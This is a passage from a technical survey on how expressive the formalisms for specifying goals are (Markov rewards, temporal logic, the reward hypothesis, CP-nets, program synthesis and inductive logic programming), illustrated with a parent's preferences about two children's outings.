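The third family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. Similarly, the parent might want Ben always to be able to have an outing to match Ana's. A designer who knows the environment can express this with an ordinary reward that penalises every state from which Ben's outing is impossible, but the list of states will be wrong if the booking rules change. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses a genuinely modal task in all environments.

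These results require a reward to rank all policies correctly, which is demanding. If the designer only wants one policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, there is always a Markov reward that makes it optimal. For example, a point per outing makes "send both" the best policy. Skalse and Abate reply that training often fails to find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones. The parent also needs this ranking on days when only one ticket is left.

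### Comparing 17 formalisms

Several other formalisms avoid some of these limits. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. Five of the formalisms can each express something that the other four can't:

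| Formalism | How it scores a policy | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | A discounted total of rewards that can change with the state of a machine with finite memory | A sharp difference between never slipping and slipping extremely rarely |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a formula about the whole run, built with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", is true | More than two grades of outcome, since each run either passes or fails |
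| Limit average reward | The average reward per step in the long run | Policies that differ only during some finite opening period |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | A discounted total, adjusted by a function of the policy's action probabilities in each state | Equal treatment from unequal, if the policy is deterministic and Sunday's state omits what Ana did |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any chosen function of the expected discounted total | Two policies with the same expected total |

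A reward machine can handle the parent's weekends by storing whether Ana went on Saturday until Sunday, although its finite memory can't count without limit. A temporal logic formula can require Ben's Sunday to match Ana's Saturday every weekend. Rare mistakes affect the two scores differently. If the agent has a fixed chance of a mistake each weekend, however small, it will almost certainly make one eventually in an endless run. The agent then scores zero under the temporal formula, while its score under the reward machine falls only slightly.

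Some preferences are about how a decision is made. Suppose one ticket is left for Ana and Ben, and their parent has no favourite but wants a coin toss to decide who gets it. Markov rewards, reward machines, temporal formulas and limit averages all score a policy by its average over possible outcomes, so the toss scores halfway between sending Ana and sending Ben and can't score higher than both. Regularised reinforcement learning can favour the toss by adding a bonus for even probabilities. An outer nonlinear reward can also favour it by giving Ana's outing 1 and Ben's 0, then scoring the policy with a function of the average that peaks at one half.

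Using the most expressive formalism isn't a practical solution. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy is tractable to optimise in general. One of the more expressive ones combines several rewards after taking their expectations, and to express everything it can, it needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is ten million reward functions. Their comparison covers only policies that ignore history, and some of its results depend on allowing arbitrary functions.

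Lexicographic rankings compare options on one criterion and use the next only to break ties. Some of them can't be represented even by an arbitrary function from policies to numbers. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a simple case that they call "safety first". For a parent with this preference, no outing is good enough to justify any added chance of a serious accident. Suppose an expected utility could express this, and the parent prefers the zoo to the park when both are safe, so *u*(zoo) > *u*(park). A zoo trip with accident probability ε must score below a safe park trip for every ε > 0. But as ε shrinks, the zoo trip's score approaches *u*(zoo), which is higher than *u*(park), so the condition fails once ε is small enough.

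Two numbers are enough to represent a preference that never trades safety for other gains. They are the probability of safety and the expected utility if nothing goes wrong. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about discounting, an agent with lexicographic rewards, which are ranked in strict order of priority, still has a best policy that is deterministic, ignores history and works from every starting state. They acknowledge that preferences which allow no trade-off may be less common in practice and remain difficult to optimise.

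### The reward hypothesis

Many reinforcement learning researchers accept some form of Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) specifies exactly which conditions preferences must meet for this to be true.

They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, and require four standard axioms from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

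- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These guarantee a utility *u* for whole histories, but not a reward for each step. For that, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any step *t* and any two continuations A and B,

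*u*(*t* then A) − *u*(*t* then B) = γ(*t*) · (*u*(A) − *u*(B)),

where γ(*t*) is between 0 and 1. Something that has already happened can make the rest matter less, but can't reverse which continuation is better. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward *r* with *u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*) for every history *h*. The discount here may vary from step to step. The theorem also has a formal proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

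The parent breaks only the fifth axiom. Let *D* be the utility of "Ben goes" minus that of "Ben stays". After Ana has gone, the parent wants Ben to go, so γ · *D* must be positive. After Ana has stayed home, γ · *D* must be negative. Since γ is never negative, *D* would have to be both positive and negative. The other counterexamples break other conditions:

| Preference | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
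| Equal treatment, when the state omits what Ana did | Temporal γ-indifference |
| Safety before everything else | Continuity |
| As much fun as possible within an expected budget | Independence and continuity |
| A coin toss between two equally good recipients | Independence |
| Two options that the person can't compare | Completeness |
| A over B, B over C and C over A | Transitivity |
| One policy over another that leads to identical histories | The assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce |

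The budget case shows how a sensible-looking objective can break independence. Suppose a picnic costs £20 and gives 1 unit of fun, a theme park costs £30 and gives 3, and the parent wants the most fun for an expected cost of at most £20. The parent chooses the picnic. Suppose next that, whichever plan the parent chooses, there is an even chance that rain will keep everyone at home at no cost. The theme park's expected cost falls to £15, so the parent switches to it. Independence rules out this switch because the chance of rain changes both plans in the same way.

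Bowling and colleagues describe their result as neither a simple confirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis. It does make the disagreement more precise. Someone who defends Markov rewards can argue that a person with cyclic preferences is confused, or that a budget on expected cost is a poor way to describe what the parent wants. Those arguments are much weaker against equal treatment, because a parent whose plans for Ben depend on what Ana did is coherent and satisfies all four standard axioms. The defender's better reply is that the designer has left something out of the state.

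### Putting the past into the state

If Sunday's state includes one extra bit recording whether Ana went, a Markov reward can give a point whenever Ben's outing matches hers. The reward then needs six numbers instead of four. More generally, any preference that satisfies the first four axioms can be represented by a reward that depends on history. The reward for each step is the change in utility it brings, given everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward generally requires complete memory of the past, which an agent with limited resources may not have.

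The amount of data needed depends on how much of the past the designer includes. With the single extra bit, there are 16 possible rules about which weekends are acceptable, and by the learning-theory bound used earlier, 58 labelled weekends are enough for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. If the learner instead allows anything in 20 weekends of decisions to matter, there are 2⁴⁰ possible records, and the same bound for a completely general rule is about 7.6 trillion labelled records. Abel and colleagues cite this growth, which they don't measure, as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

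There are useful options in between. A parent who cares about how many more outings one child has had than the other needs a tally with 41 possible values over 20 weekends. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds a running quantity to the state, so that an agent can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a range. Keeping Ana's lead between −1 and 1 would be such a goal.

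Enlarging the state therefore works well when someone knows what it needs to record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of keeping a promise, which a reward can't easily express without carefully chosen features, because the state has to record that someone made the promise. But a bigger state doesn't fix every failure. Recording that a toss took place can make the coin toss preference expressible, but a single number still can't give safety strict priority over everything else.

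### Conditional preferences and weighted goals

Some languages represent preferences between outcomes directly, without rewards for steps. One is the conditional preference network, or CP-net. It has a table for each feature showing which value the person prefers, other things being equal, and the table may depend on other features. The parent can write "if Ana goes, I'd rather Ben went; if Ana stays, I'd rather Ben stayed", and the same with the names swapped. Each child's table then depends on whether the other child goes, which creates a loop. Many methods for CP-nets assume there are no loops, and a network without loops can't represent the parent's preference, because at least one child's table would have to leave out the other child.

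Even with loops, a CP-net can't express some ordinary trade-offs. Suppose another parent wants each child to go whether or not the other does, but would choose Ben if only one could go. The tables can record that going is better than staying for each child, which ranks "both" first and "neither" last. But they leave "only Ana" and "only Ben" unranked against each other, because these differ in two features. The tables can also become very long. If Ben should go exactly when most of his nine cousins go, his table needs a row for each of the 512 combinations of cousins.

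Weighted logical goals, which Uckelman and colleagues study, can avoid the first problem by giving Ben's outing a larger weight. If each goal is a single fact, the language can't express equal treatment, as shown earlier. If a goal can join any number of facts with "and", the language can express every utility function over yes/no features, but sometimes only with an enormous number of goals. For a parent who minds each unequal outing separately, the score over 20 outings is the sum of 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*ab* for each outing, which takes 61 weighted goals, counting the constant as one. For a parent who thinks a single unequal outing spoils the whole year, the score is the product of the same 20 expressions, which multiplies out to 4²⁰ terms, or about 1.1 trillion. This language has no shorter version, because each function has only one such expansion. If goals can also use "if and only if",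 a single goal with 20 parts expresses the same preference.

### Cycles and gaps

A single numerical score can't represent cyclic preferences, however expressive the language that computes it. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores must satisfy *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Lexicographic scores can't represent the cycle either, because their ordering is also transitive.

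A family can produce such a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose Ana ranks the zoo above the pool and the pool above the museum. Ben ranks the pool first, then the museum, then the zoo. The parent ranks the museum first, then the zoo, then the pool. In pairwise votes, the zoo beats the pool, the pool beats the museum and the museum beats the zoo, each by two to one. A learner that fits scores to these three results with the exponential choice rule gives all three places the same score, which would mean the family has no preference among them.

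Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve a cycle. Their view has some merit, since the cycle leaves no favourite place for a system to choose on the family's behalf. But a system that reports "no preference" still misdescribes the family and leaves out the conflict between the votes. A language that scores pairs of options instead of single options could record the cycle, though someone would still need a rule for choosing.

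Scores also can't represent the absence of a preference between two options, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, and often it doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind.

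### Expressivity, structure and tractability

The proofs can't show how often people hold most of the other excluded preferences. One counterexample proves a language incomplete, however many people hold that preference. Finding out how many real wishes fit a language takes surveys and interviews. The proofs also address only whether a language can express a preference exactly, but a Markov reward that gets a ranking slightly wrong may still be good enough. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a person could lose when a single reward approximates a combination of several.

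Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that every representation of preferences has to balance expressivity against structure and tractability. A plain list of comparisons between possible futures could record any preferences, including cycles and gaps, but it would be extremely long and would give little guidance about choices that aren't on it. Unrestricted utility functions have a similar weakness. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they might like apples more, or they might assign a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. The purchases fit both hypotheses and can't distinguish between them unless the language is restricted. Some utility functions are also too hard to maximise, or even to compute.

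Two ways of stating nearly the same goal can also differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more", which lead to similar behaviour. The second is probably easier to plan with, since a person can start from a single dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid. Among formal languages, they list average rewards as more expressive than discounted ones, but note that average rewards are harder to compute with.

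Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a practical alternative should be as compact as a reward function while capturing more of what people care about. They suggest temporal logics and reward machines for preferences that extend over time, and CP-nets or scores with several components for options that people can't compare. A reward machine that stores one fact about Saturday would be enough for the parent's weekends.

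## Program synthesis experiments: richer grammars, more failures

A more expressive language gives a learner more hypotheses to search through. Program synthesis, in which software writes a program from a description of what it must do, is a good place to measure how much harder this makes the search. Researchers can run the same tool on the same problem and change only the language.

In syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS, the user supplies a specification, which is a logical formula that the program must satisfy for every input, and a grammar, which defines the programs the tool may consider. Many tools then run a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner proposes a program that agrees with all the examples so far. A checker either proves that the program meets the specification or returns an input on which it fails. That input, with the right answer, becomes a new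 example, and the learner tries again.

Suppose the specification requires a program that returns true exactly when the parent treats Ana and Ben alike, and the grammar contains `a` (Ana goes), `b` (Ben goes), "not", "and", "or" and "==". A learner that tries short programs first proposes `a`, which the checker rejects because it is wrong when only Ana goes. The learner then proposes `b`, which is wrong when neither goes, and `not a`, which is wrong when both go. The shortest program that agrees with all three counterexamples is `a == b`, and the checker accepts it. Without "==" in the grammar, the learner would propose `not a or b`, which wrongly returns true when only Ben goes. It would need that fourth counterexample before reaching `(a and b) or not (a or b)`.

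### Five solvers and six grammars

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, tested five solvers on 180 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. Each problem asks for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true every time a program goes round a loop and is strong enough to prove that the program ends correctly. They repeated the runs with six grammars, each containing the one before:

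| Grammar | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Equalities | Tests of whether two integers are equal |
| Intervals | "Greater than" and "less than" |
| Octagons | Addition and subtraction |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by a constant |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of one variable by another |
| Peano | Arbitrary integer arithmetic |

Richer grammars let the solvers handle some new problems, but every solver also began to fail on problems it had solved with smaller grammars. Adding multiplication by a constant made one solver, CVC4, fail on 21 such problems, 18 of which it had solved with the Intervals grammar. Adding multiplication of variables made another, LoopInvGen, fail on 10. As the grammars grew, each solver's total failures first fell and then rose. The larger grammars still contained every solution from the smaller ones, but the solvers no longer found those solutions in time.

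One of the problems concerns a short loop in which *x* counts up from 0 to *n*, while *y* starts at *m* and begins to increase once *x* has passed *m*. The invariant has to prove that *y* ends equal to *n*. LoopInvGen found no solution with Equalities, and its results with the other grammars were:

| Grammar | Rounds of the loop | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 19 | 0.32 |
| Octagons | 57 | 2.49 |
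| Polyhedra | 57 | 2.48 |
| Polynomials | 76 | 55.3 |
| Peano | 88 | 68.0 |

With Polyhedra and Peano, the solver ended with exactly the same invariant. That invariant uses only comparisons, "and" and "or", so Intervals could already express it, and the additional arithmetic didn't help. Along the way, the Peano run produced conditions such as *x*²*y* > 1, which fitted the examples so far but were unlikely to be right in general. Peano took 4.6 times as many rounds as Intervals, and each round took 46 times as long on average.

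Padhi and colleagues separate these two causes across all 180 problems by comparing pairs of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same problem with different grammars. The run with the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. In 67% of those pairs, the number of rounds stayed the same, which points to a larger search. In another 27%, the number of rounds rose, which they attribute to overfitting, with the learner choosing more programs that fitted the examples but broke the specification. The comparison covers only successful runs of one solver, so it doesn't show which cause was behind CVC4's 21 failures.

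### No free lunch in synthesis

Padhi and colleagues also prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Their no-free-lunch theorem for finite domains rests on a count. A deterministic learner's next proposal depends only on the counterexamples it has seen. With |*X*| possible inputs and |*Y*| possible outputs, the number of different sequences of at most *m* counterexamples is

*T*(*m*) = Σ |*X*|! · |*Y*|ⁱ / (|*X*| − *i*)!, summed from *i* = 0 to *m*.

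The learner makes at most one proposal after each sequence. If the grammar can express more than *T*(*m*) functions, there are some that the learner never proposes within *m* counterexamples, so it fails on a specification that requires one of them. Another learner could solve the same problem by proposing the required function first.

The parent's ten yes/no predicates give 1,024 possible inputs. With two possible outputs for each, the fully general language can express 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. That is more than *T*(93), so for any learner there is some rule it can't learn from 93 counterexamples, even if the checker always picks the most helpful ones. The learning-theory guarantee for the same language needed more than 512 examples, but those were drawn at random.

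A second theorem covers infinite domains but is less relevant in practice. It requires a grammar that can express uncountably many functions, but finite programs over a countable vocabulary can express only countably many.

Another of their theorems shows that enlarging a grammar never reduces the number of wrong programs that fit a given set of examples. Suppose the parent approved of sending both children on a dry day and disapproved of sending only Ana on a wet one. If the grammar includes the weather, "it is dry" fits both answers as well as "both or neither" does. A grammar without the weather avoids this mistake, but it can't express the rule of a parent who does care about rain.

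### Running several grammars at once

Padhi and colleagues' first remedy, PLearn, runs a copy of the solver on each grammar up to the richest one allowed and returns the first solution found. If the richest is Polyhedra, PLearn runs four copies, starting with Equalities. With PLearn, all five solvers failed less often at a given grammar level, and they tended to fail less as the grammars grew.

The copies use a lot of computing time and repeat one another's work. The second remedy, hybrid enumeration, searches all the grammars in a single process and builds each expression at most once. It orders the search by a rough count of possible expressions, which is the number of symbols in a grammar raised to the power of the expression's length. Long expressions in a small grammar can therefore come before short ones in a large grammar. On the 2018 competition's invariant problems, LoopInvGen with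 hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds, including two that no entrant had solved. The version that won the competition solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

This is a practical form of the soft preference for simple hypotheses described earlier. It works because the checker rejects any wrong program that a small grammar produces.

### Proving that a grammar is too small

A synthesis problem is unrealizable if no program in the grammar meets the specification. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of finding the larger of two numbers *x* and *y* with a grammar that contains only *x*, *y*, 0, 1 and addition. Every program in this grammar computes a linear function *f*, so *f*(0,0) + *f*(1,1) must equal *f*(0,1) + *f*(1,0). No such program can meet the specification, which requires *f*(0,0) + *f*(1,1) to be 1 and *f*(0,1) + *f*(1,0)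 to be 2. The same arithmetic earlier ruled out separate weights for Ana and Ben.

The proof needs only four inputs, although the grammar contains infinitely many programs. If the grammar allows only conjunctions, the parent's case needs just three, provided the parent's answers are trustworthy. The crossing-out method showed that only the empty conjunction accepts "both" and "neither". It accepts every outcome, including "only Ana", which the parent rejects, so the language is too small to express the parent's rule.

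Hu and colleagues automated such proofs in a tool called Nope. It turns the grammar into a program that makes arbitrary choices. Each path through the program builds one expression and evaluates it on all the examples. A standard program analyser then tries to prove that no path gets every example right. Hu and colleagues tested Nope on 132 variants of competition problems, made unsolvable by allowing too few additions or "if" statements or by removing necessary constants. Nope proved 59 of them unsolvable, in about 16 seconds on average. Existing solvers proved none before timing out. Nope succeeded on all 45 variants with missing constants, but on only one of the 30 with too few additions, where the grammars were much larger.

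Whether a SyGuS problem has a solution is undecidable in general, so no tool can settle every case. Hu and colleagues also prove that some unrealizable problems have a solution for every finite set of examples, so examples alone can't show that these problems are unrealizable. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (Nagy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. The program must set *x* equal to *y*, but its grammar only allows it to compare *y* with fixed numbers and assign fixed numbers to *x*. A parent who wants to spend the same on both children would have the same problem if the language allowed only rules such as "if Ana got £20, give Ben £20". For any finite record of spending, some list of these rules would fit, but any such list would fail on amounts it doesn't mention.

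Researchers have automated more of this work since 2019. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate which outputs a grammar can produce on the given examples. If a grammar can only add up multiples of 3*x*, for example, every output at *x* = 1 is a multiple of 3, so no program in the grammar can return 4 for that input. The paper's tool, Nay, proved 70 of the same 132 variants unrealizable. The paper also shows that unrealizability over a finite set of examples is decidable for linear integer arithmetic, with or without conditionals.

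Nagy and colleagues' tool, Wuldo, can also prove cases that need infinitely many examples, including the one with fixed numbers. It relies on general facts about parts of the grammar, such as "every expression of this type is a multiple of three". Wuldo completed 29 of 33 proofs when people supplied these facts, but when it had to find them itself, it completed none of the 132 that Nope and Nay had attempted.

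Work on distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate, provides the most useful distinction for value learning. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2025) separates problems that a richer grammar would solve from problems that no grammar would solve, for instance because the protocol lacks a state variable. These correspond to the grammar gap and the vocabulary gap. Egolf and Tripakis created 123 unrealizable problems by deleting things that a reasonable user might forget. Their tool, PolySemist, recognised 80 of them as unrealizable within an hour, while the previous best tool recognised 16. PolySemist gives the same answer for both kinds of gap, so the user still has to find out what is missing.

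A tool can also offer a program when no perfect one exists. *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) proposes a method that works whether or not the problem is realizable. When a problem is unrealizable, the solver cvc5, the successor to CVC4, only reports that fact. A value learner that fits the best available weights produces an answer in both cases, but it usually doesn't report that the problem is unrealizable. The learner that concluded the parent had no preference is an example.

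### Time-outs

Most failed searches end without a proof that the language contains no solution. In *Program Synthesis using Abstraction Refinement*, Wang, Dillig and Singh (2017) tested a tool called Blaze on 108 tasks of transforming text, such as reformatting names and phone numbers. The user supplies input-output examples, and Blaze searches a domain-specific language whose programs join pieces of the input. They also ran three other methods, including Microsoft's FlashFill, and gave every method ten minutes per task.

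Blaze solved 90 tasks, including every task that any other method solved. All four methods timed out on the remaining 18. Wang and colleagues found that for most of these, the domain-specific language couldn't express the desired program. Blaze's algorithm runs until it finds a program or proves that none exists, but on these 18 tasks it did neither in the time allowed.

More computing time might have let CVC4 find the invariants it missed, but no amount would have solved most of the text tasks Blaze failed. A user who sees only a time-out in both cases can't tell whether to wait or to change the language.

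### Learning a library of routines

Some systems extend their own vocabulary. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, solves a set of tasks, then saves fragments that recur in the solutions as routines in a library. It also trains a neural network to guide later searches with the enlarged library. One successor, Stitch, finds useful routines much faster. Another, LILO, uses a language model to propose programs and give the routines readable names.

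Suppose a library learner starts with ten predicates plus "and", "or" and "not". It has often needed `(x and y) or not (x or y)`, so it names that expression `same(x, y)`. The parent's rule then takes three symbols instead of eight. By Padhi and colleagues' rough count, the number of symbol sequences to search falls from 13⁸ (about 816 million) to 14³ (2,744).

The routine doesn't let the language express anything new, because each call to `same` is shorthand for its definition. Library learning therefore helps with length gaps, whereas adding "same for both" to the conjunctions closed a grammar gap. A library also depends on the tasks the system has already solved. If equal treatment is the first task of its kind, the system has no repeated fragment to name, so it must find the long version first.

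### Language models that write code

Language models can write in general-purpose languages, so nobody has to design a small grammar to make the search manageable. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared two language models with specialised tools on four kinds of synthesis. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while Qwen, a smaller open model, could keep trying until time ran out. On 148 SyGuS problems, GPT-5 solved 143, the specialised tool cvc5 solved 137 and Qwen solved 96.

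Egolf and colleagues also removed the grammar from the prompt on 171 protocol problems and accepted any program that passed the check. GPT-5 then solved 149 problems, up from 136, and Qwen solved 133, up from 102. PolySemist, which needs the grammar, solved 140. Padhi and colleagues' solvers often did worse when the grammar grew, but both language models did better without one. A larger grammar gives a solver that lists programs in order more programs to list, whereas a language model writes a plausible program directly and must meet the grammar as an extra condition. About 30% of Qwen's responses broke the grammar. GPT-5's never did, yet its score improved too. Egolf and colleagues point out that the task is easier without the grammar because more programs count as solutions.

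The choice of language still affected how well the models did. In another test, they had to design controllers that meet a specification in temporal logic. GPT-5 solved 150 of 433 problems when it wrote the controllers in AIGER, a low-level format for logic circuits, and 229 when it wrote them in SMV, which has named variables and readable formulas. It made 145 syntax errors in AIGER and 51 in SMV. Both formats can describe the controllers, so the difference came from how easily the model could write them. The specialised tool produced 396 solutions, though later models have probably narrowed that gap.

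A general-purpose language removes most grammar gaps because it can express any computable rule over its inputs, but its programs still depend on the functions they can call and the data they receive. A model can easily write `ana_out(day) == ben_out(day)`, but `ben_out` has to exist and has to detect outings with the grandmother who keeps no calendar. The same limit applies when researchers have language models write reward functions as code. A model with access to the family's messages might find Ben's outings there and write `ben_out` itself, which older synthesizers could not do, but something would still have to prompt it to look for them.

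Egolf and colleagues used only realizable problems in the SyGuS and controller tests, so the results don't show how often a language model would recognise an impossible task instead of writing a plausible program that leaves Ben out.

### A checker and a parent

The main difference between synthesis and value learning is that a synthesis user starts by writing a specification. The user has already expressed what they want in logic, and the grammar only restricts which programs may achieve it. The parent has written no specification, so the learner has to find out what one would contain. A SyGuS tool can prove that no program in the grammar satisfies a specification, but it can't detect that the user forgot to include Ben.

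A checker also covers every input, while the parent reacts only to days that happen or that someone describes. If a day when both children stay home never comes up, the parent will never provide a counterexample to the rule "both must go."

This makes it riskier to return the first solution from several grammars. A wrong program from a small grammar only wastes time when there is a checker to reject it, but with a parent it may fit every answer so far and go into use. Programming by example, the kind of synthesis that Blaze performs, is closer to value learning in this respect. Padhi and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because any program that fits the examples counts as correct there. They cite Inala and Singh, who found that searching increasingly expressive grammars required far fewer examples to find programs that worked on new data. Starting with a small grammar therefore seems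 sensible for value learning too, but the learner has no checker to show when it should move to a larger one.

Proofs that a language is too small carry over better, provided the answers are right. If no rule in the language fits a set of answers that the parent stands by, no rule in it fits the whole preference either. But a mistaken answer can look the same as a missing concept. If the parent gives opposite answers about two days with identical records, the learner can ask about both days again. If the parent repeats both answers, the records are probably missing something.

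## Inductive logic programming and grammar induction: restrictions chosen by hand

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is closer to the parent's situation than synthesis from a specification is, because an ILP system learns only from examples and background facts. The user also writes the language bias, which restricts the rules the system may consider. Each restriction is usually a line of text, so the effect of leaving one out is easy to see.

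### Learning the parent's rule

Suppose Ana and Ben each go swimming, go climbing or stay at home every day, and the parent accepts any day on which both do the same. The background facts record what happened:

```
ana_does(mon, swim).    ben_does(mon, swim).    dry(mon).
ana_does(tue, home).    ben_does(tue, home).
ana_does(wed, climb).   ben_does(wed, home).
```

The parent accepts Monday and Tuesday, so `acceptable(mon)` and `acceptable(tue)` are positive examples, while `acceptable(wed)` is a negative one. The system searches for rules that, combined with the facts, imply the positive examples and not the negative one. This rule does so:

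`acceptable(D) ← ana_does(D, X), ben_does(D, X)`

The variable X stands for any activity, and using it twice forces the two activities to match. The rule therefore also covers activities that the family takes up later. Most ILP systems treat any unlisted fact as false, so if nobody records that Ben swam on Monday, the rule classifies Monday as unacceptable.

The most popular way to write a language bias is with mode declarations. For this task they could be:

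```
modeh(1, acceptable(+day)).
modeb(1, ana_does(+day, -activity)).
modeb(1, ben_does(+day, +activity)).
modeb(1, dry(+day)).
```

The first line gives the conclusion that rules may draw, and the others give the conditions they may use. The number, called the recall, limits how many times a rule may use that condition. A plus sign marks a variable that must already appear in the rule, and a minus sign marks one that the condition can introduce.

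Cropper and Dumančić explain how Aleph, one of the most popular ILP systems, uses such declarations. Aleph picks a positive example and builds the most specific rule that explains it. For Monday, that rule has all three conditions. Aleph then searches the more general versions of the rule, starting with the one that has no conditions. By default, a rule's score is the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative examples it covers. Suppose the parent has labelled six days acceptable, five of them dry, and four days unacceptable, one of them dry.

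| Conditions in the rule | Acceptable days covered | Unacceptable days covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana does something | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| The day is dry | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ana and Ben do the same | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| They do the same and the day is dry | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the user deletes the declaration for `ben_does`, the facts about Ben stay in the file, but no rule can use them. The best remaining rule is that a day is acceptable if it is dry, which is right on eight of the ten days. Aleph can return this rule if the user has set it to tolerate noisy examples. A system that must fit every example would find no solution. That would be more informative here, but such a system would also fail whenever a parent mislabelled a day.

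Setting the recall too low can have the same effect. Suppose the facts use one predicate, `does(child, day, activity)`, for both children. The parent's rule uses this predicate twice, so a recall of 1 excludes the rule even though the vocabulary is complete.

Other systems use metarules, which are templates for whole rules. The "chain" metarule is P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), where the system can replace P, Q and R with any suitable predicates. Replacing P with "grandparent" and both Q and R with "parent" gives the rule that A is B's grandparent if A is the parent of some C who is the parent of B. The parent's rule has a different shape, P(D) ← Q(D,X), R(D,X), so a system with only the chain metarule can't learn it.

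Metarules also determine whether a rule can refer to itself. Suppose the parent judges a list of weekends and accepts it if the children did the same as each other on every weekend. With recursion, two rules are enough: an empty list is acceptable, and any other list is acceptable if its first weekend and the rest of the list are both acceptable. Without a recursive metarule, the system needs a separate rule for each length of list. Cropper and Dumančić show the same problem with a program that finds the last letter of a word. Without a recursive metarule, the system may have every background relation it needs and still be unable to learn a program that works for words of any length.

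Some limits come from default settings that a user may never look at. *Efficient lifting of symmetry breaking constraints for complex combinatorial problems* (Tarzariol, Gebser and colleagues, 2022) uses the ILASP system to learn constraints that rule out redundant solutions to configuration problems. By default, ILASP allows at most three variables and three conditions in a rule. The constraint "reject any day on which Ana does X, Ben does Y, and X differs from Y" just fits within these limits. If the parent makes an exception for birthdays, the constraint needs a fourth condition and falls outside the language. Tarzariol and colleagues note that the user has to define the bias by hand for each program.

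### What a weaker bias costs

Allowing longer rules is the obvious remedy, but search times then grow very quickly. *Learning Logic Programs By Discovering Where Not to Search* (Cropper and Hocquette, 2023) includes a benchmark where the learner must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. The simplest of these tasks needs a rule with six conditions. An older version of ILASP, which lists every possible rule before it starts learning, took 2 seconds to list the rules with three conditions, 20 seconds for four and 12 minutes for five.

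Cropper and Hocquette look for restrictions that save time without excluding anything useful. Their system, Disco, derives these restrictions from the background facts before it uses any examples. If no number in the facts is both odd and even, for instance, Disco drops every rule that requires a number to be both, because such a rule could never apply. Cropper and Hocquette prove that, given the facts, these restrictions never remove the smallest correct set of rules.

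Cropper and Hocquette compared Disco with Popper, the same system without the discovered restrictions, on 28 tasks. Disco was never slower, and on a task about rock-paper-scissors it cut the number of possible rules from 1,189,916 to 70,270 and the learning time from 37 seconds to 6. Accuracy rose on four tasks and stayed the same on the other 24. The largest gain, from 90% to 100%, was on summing a list. Accuracy improved partly because Popper sometimes ran out of time before it found a good solution. Cropper and Hocquette also cite the finite-class bound, which favours the smaller space when both spaces contain the right answer.

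The benefit grew with the length of the rules. On a simple game called minimal decay, with a limit of 20 minutes, the results were:

| Maximum rule size | Popper, seconds | Disco, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 113 | 10 |
| 7 | 864 | 23 |
| 8 | Timed out | 47 |
| 10 | Timed out | 52 |

These restrictions are reliable only if the facts they come from are representative. Suppose that in the first month Ana and Ben never do the same thing on the same day. Disco would infer that `ana_does` and `ben_does` exclude each other and drop the parent's rule. This does no harm on that month's records, because the rule wouldn't cover any of those days. But Cropper and Hocquette suggest reusing discovered restrictions across tasks to save time, and a designer who reused this one after the children started swimming together would exclude the right rule.

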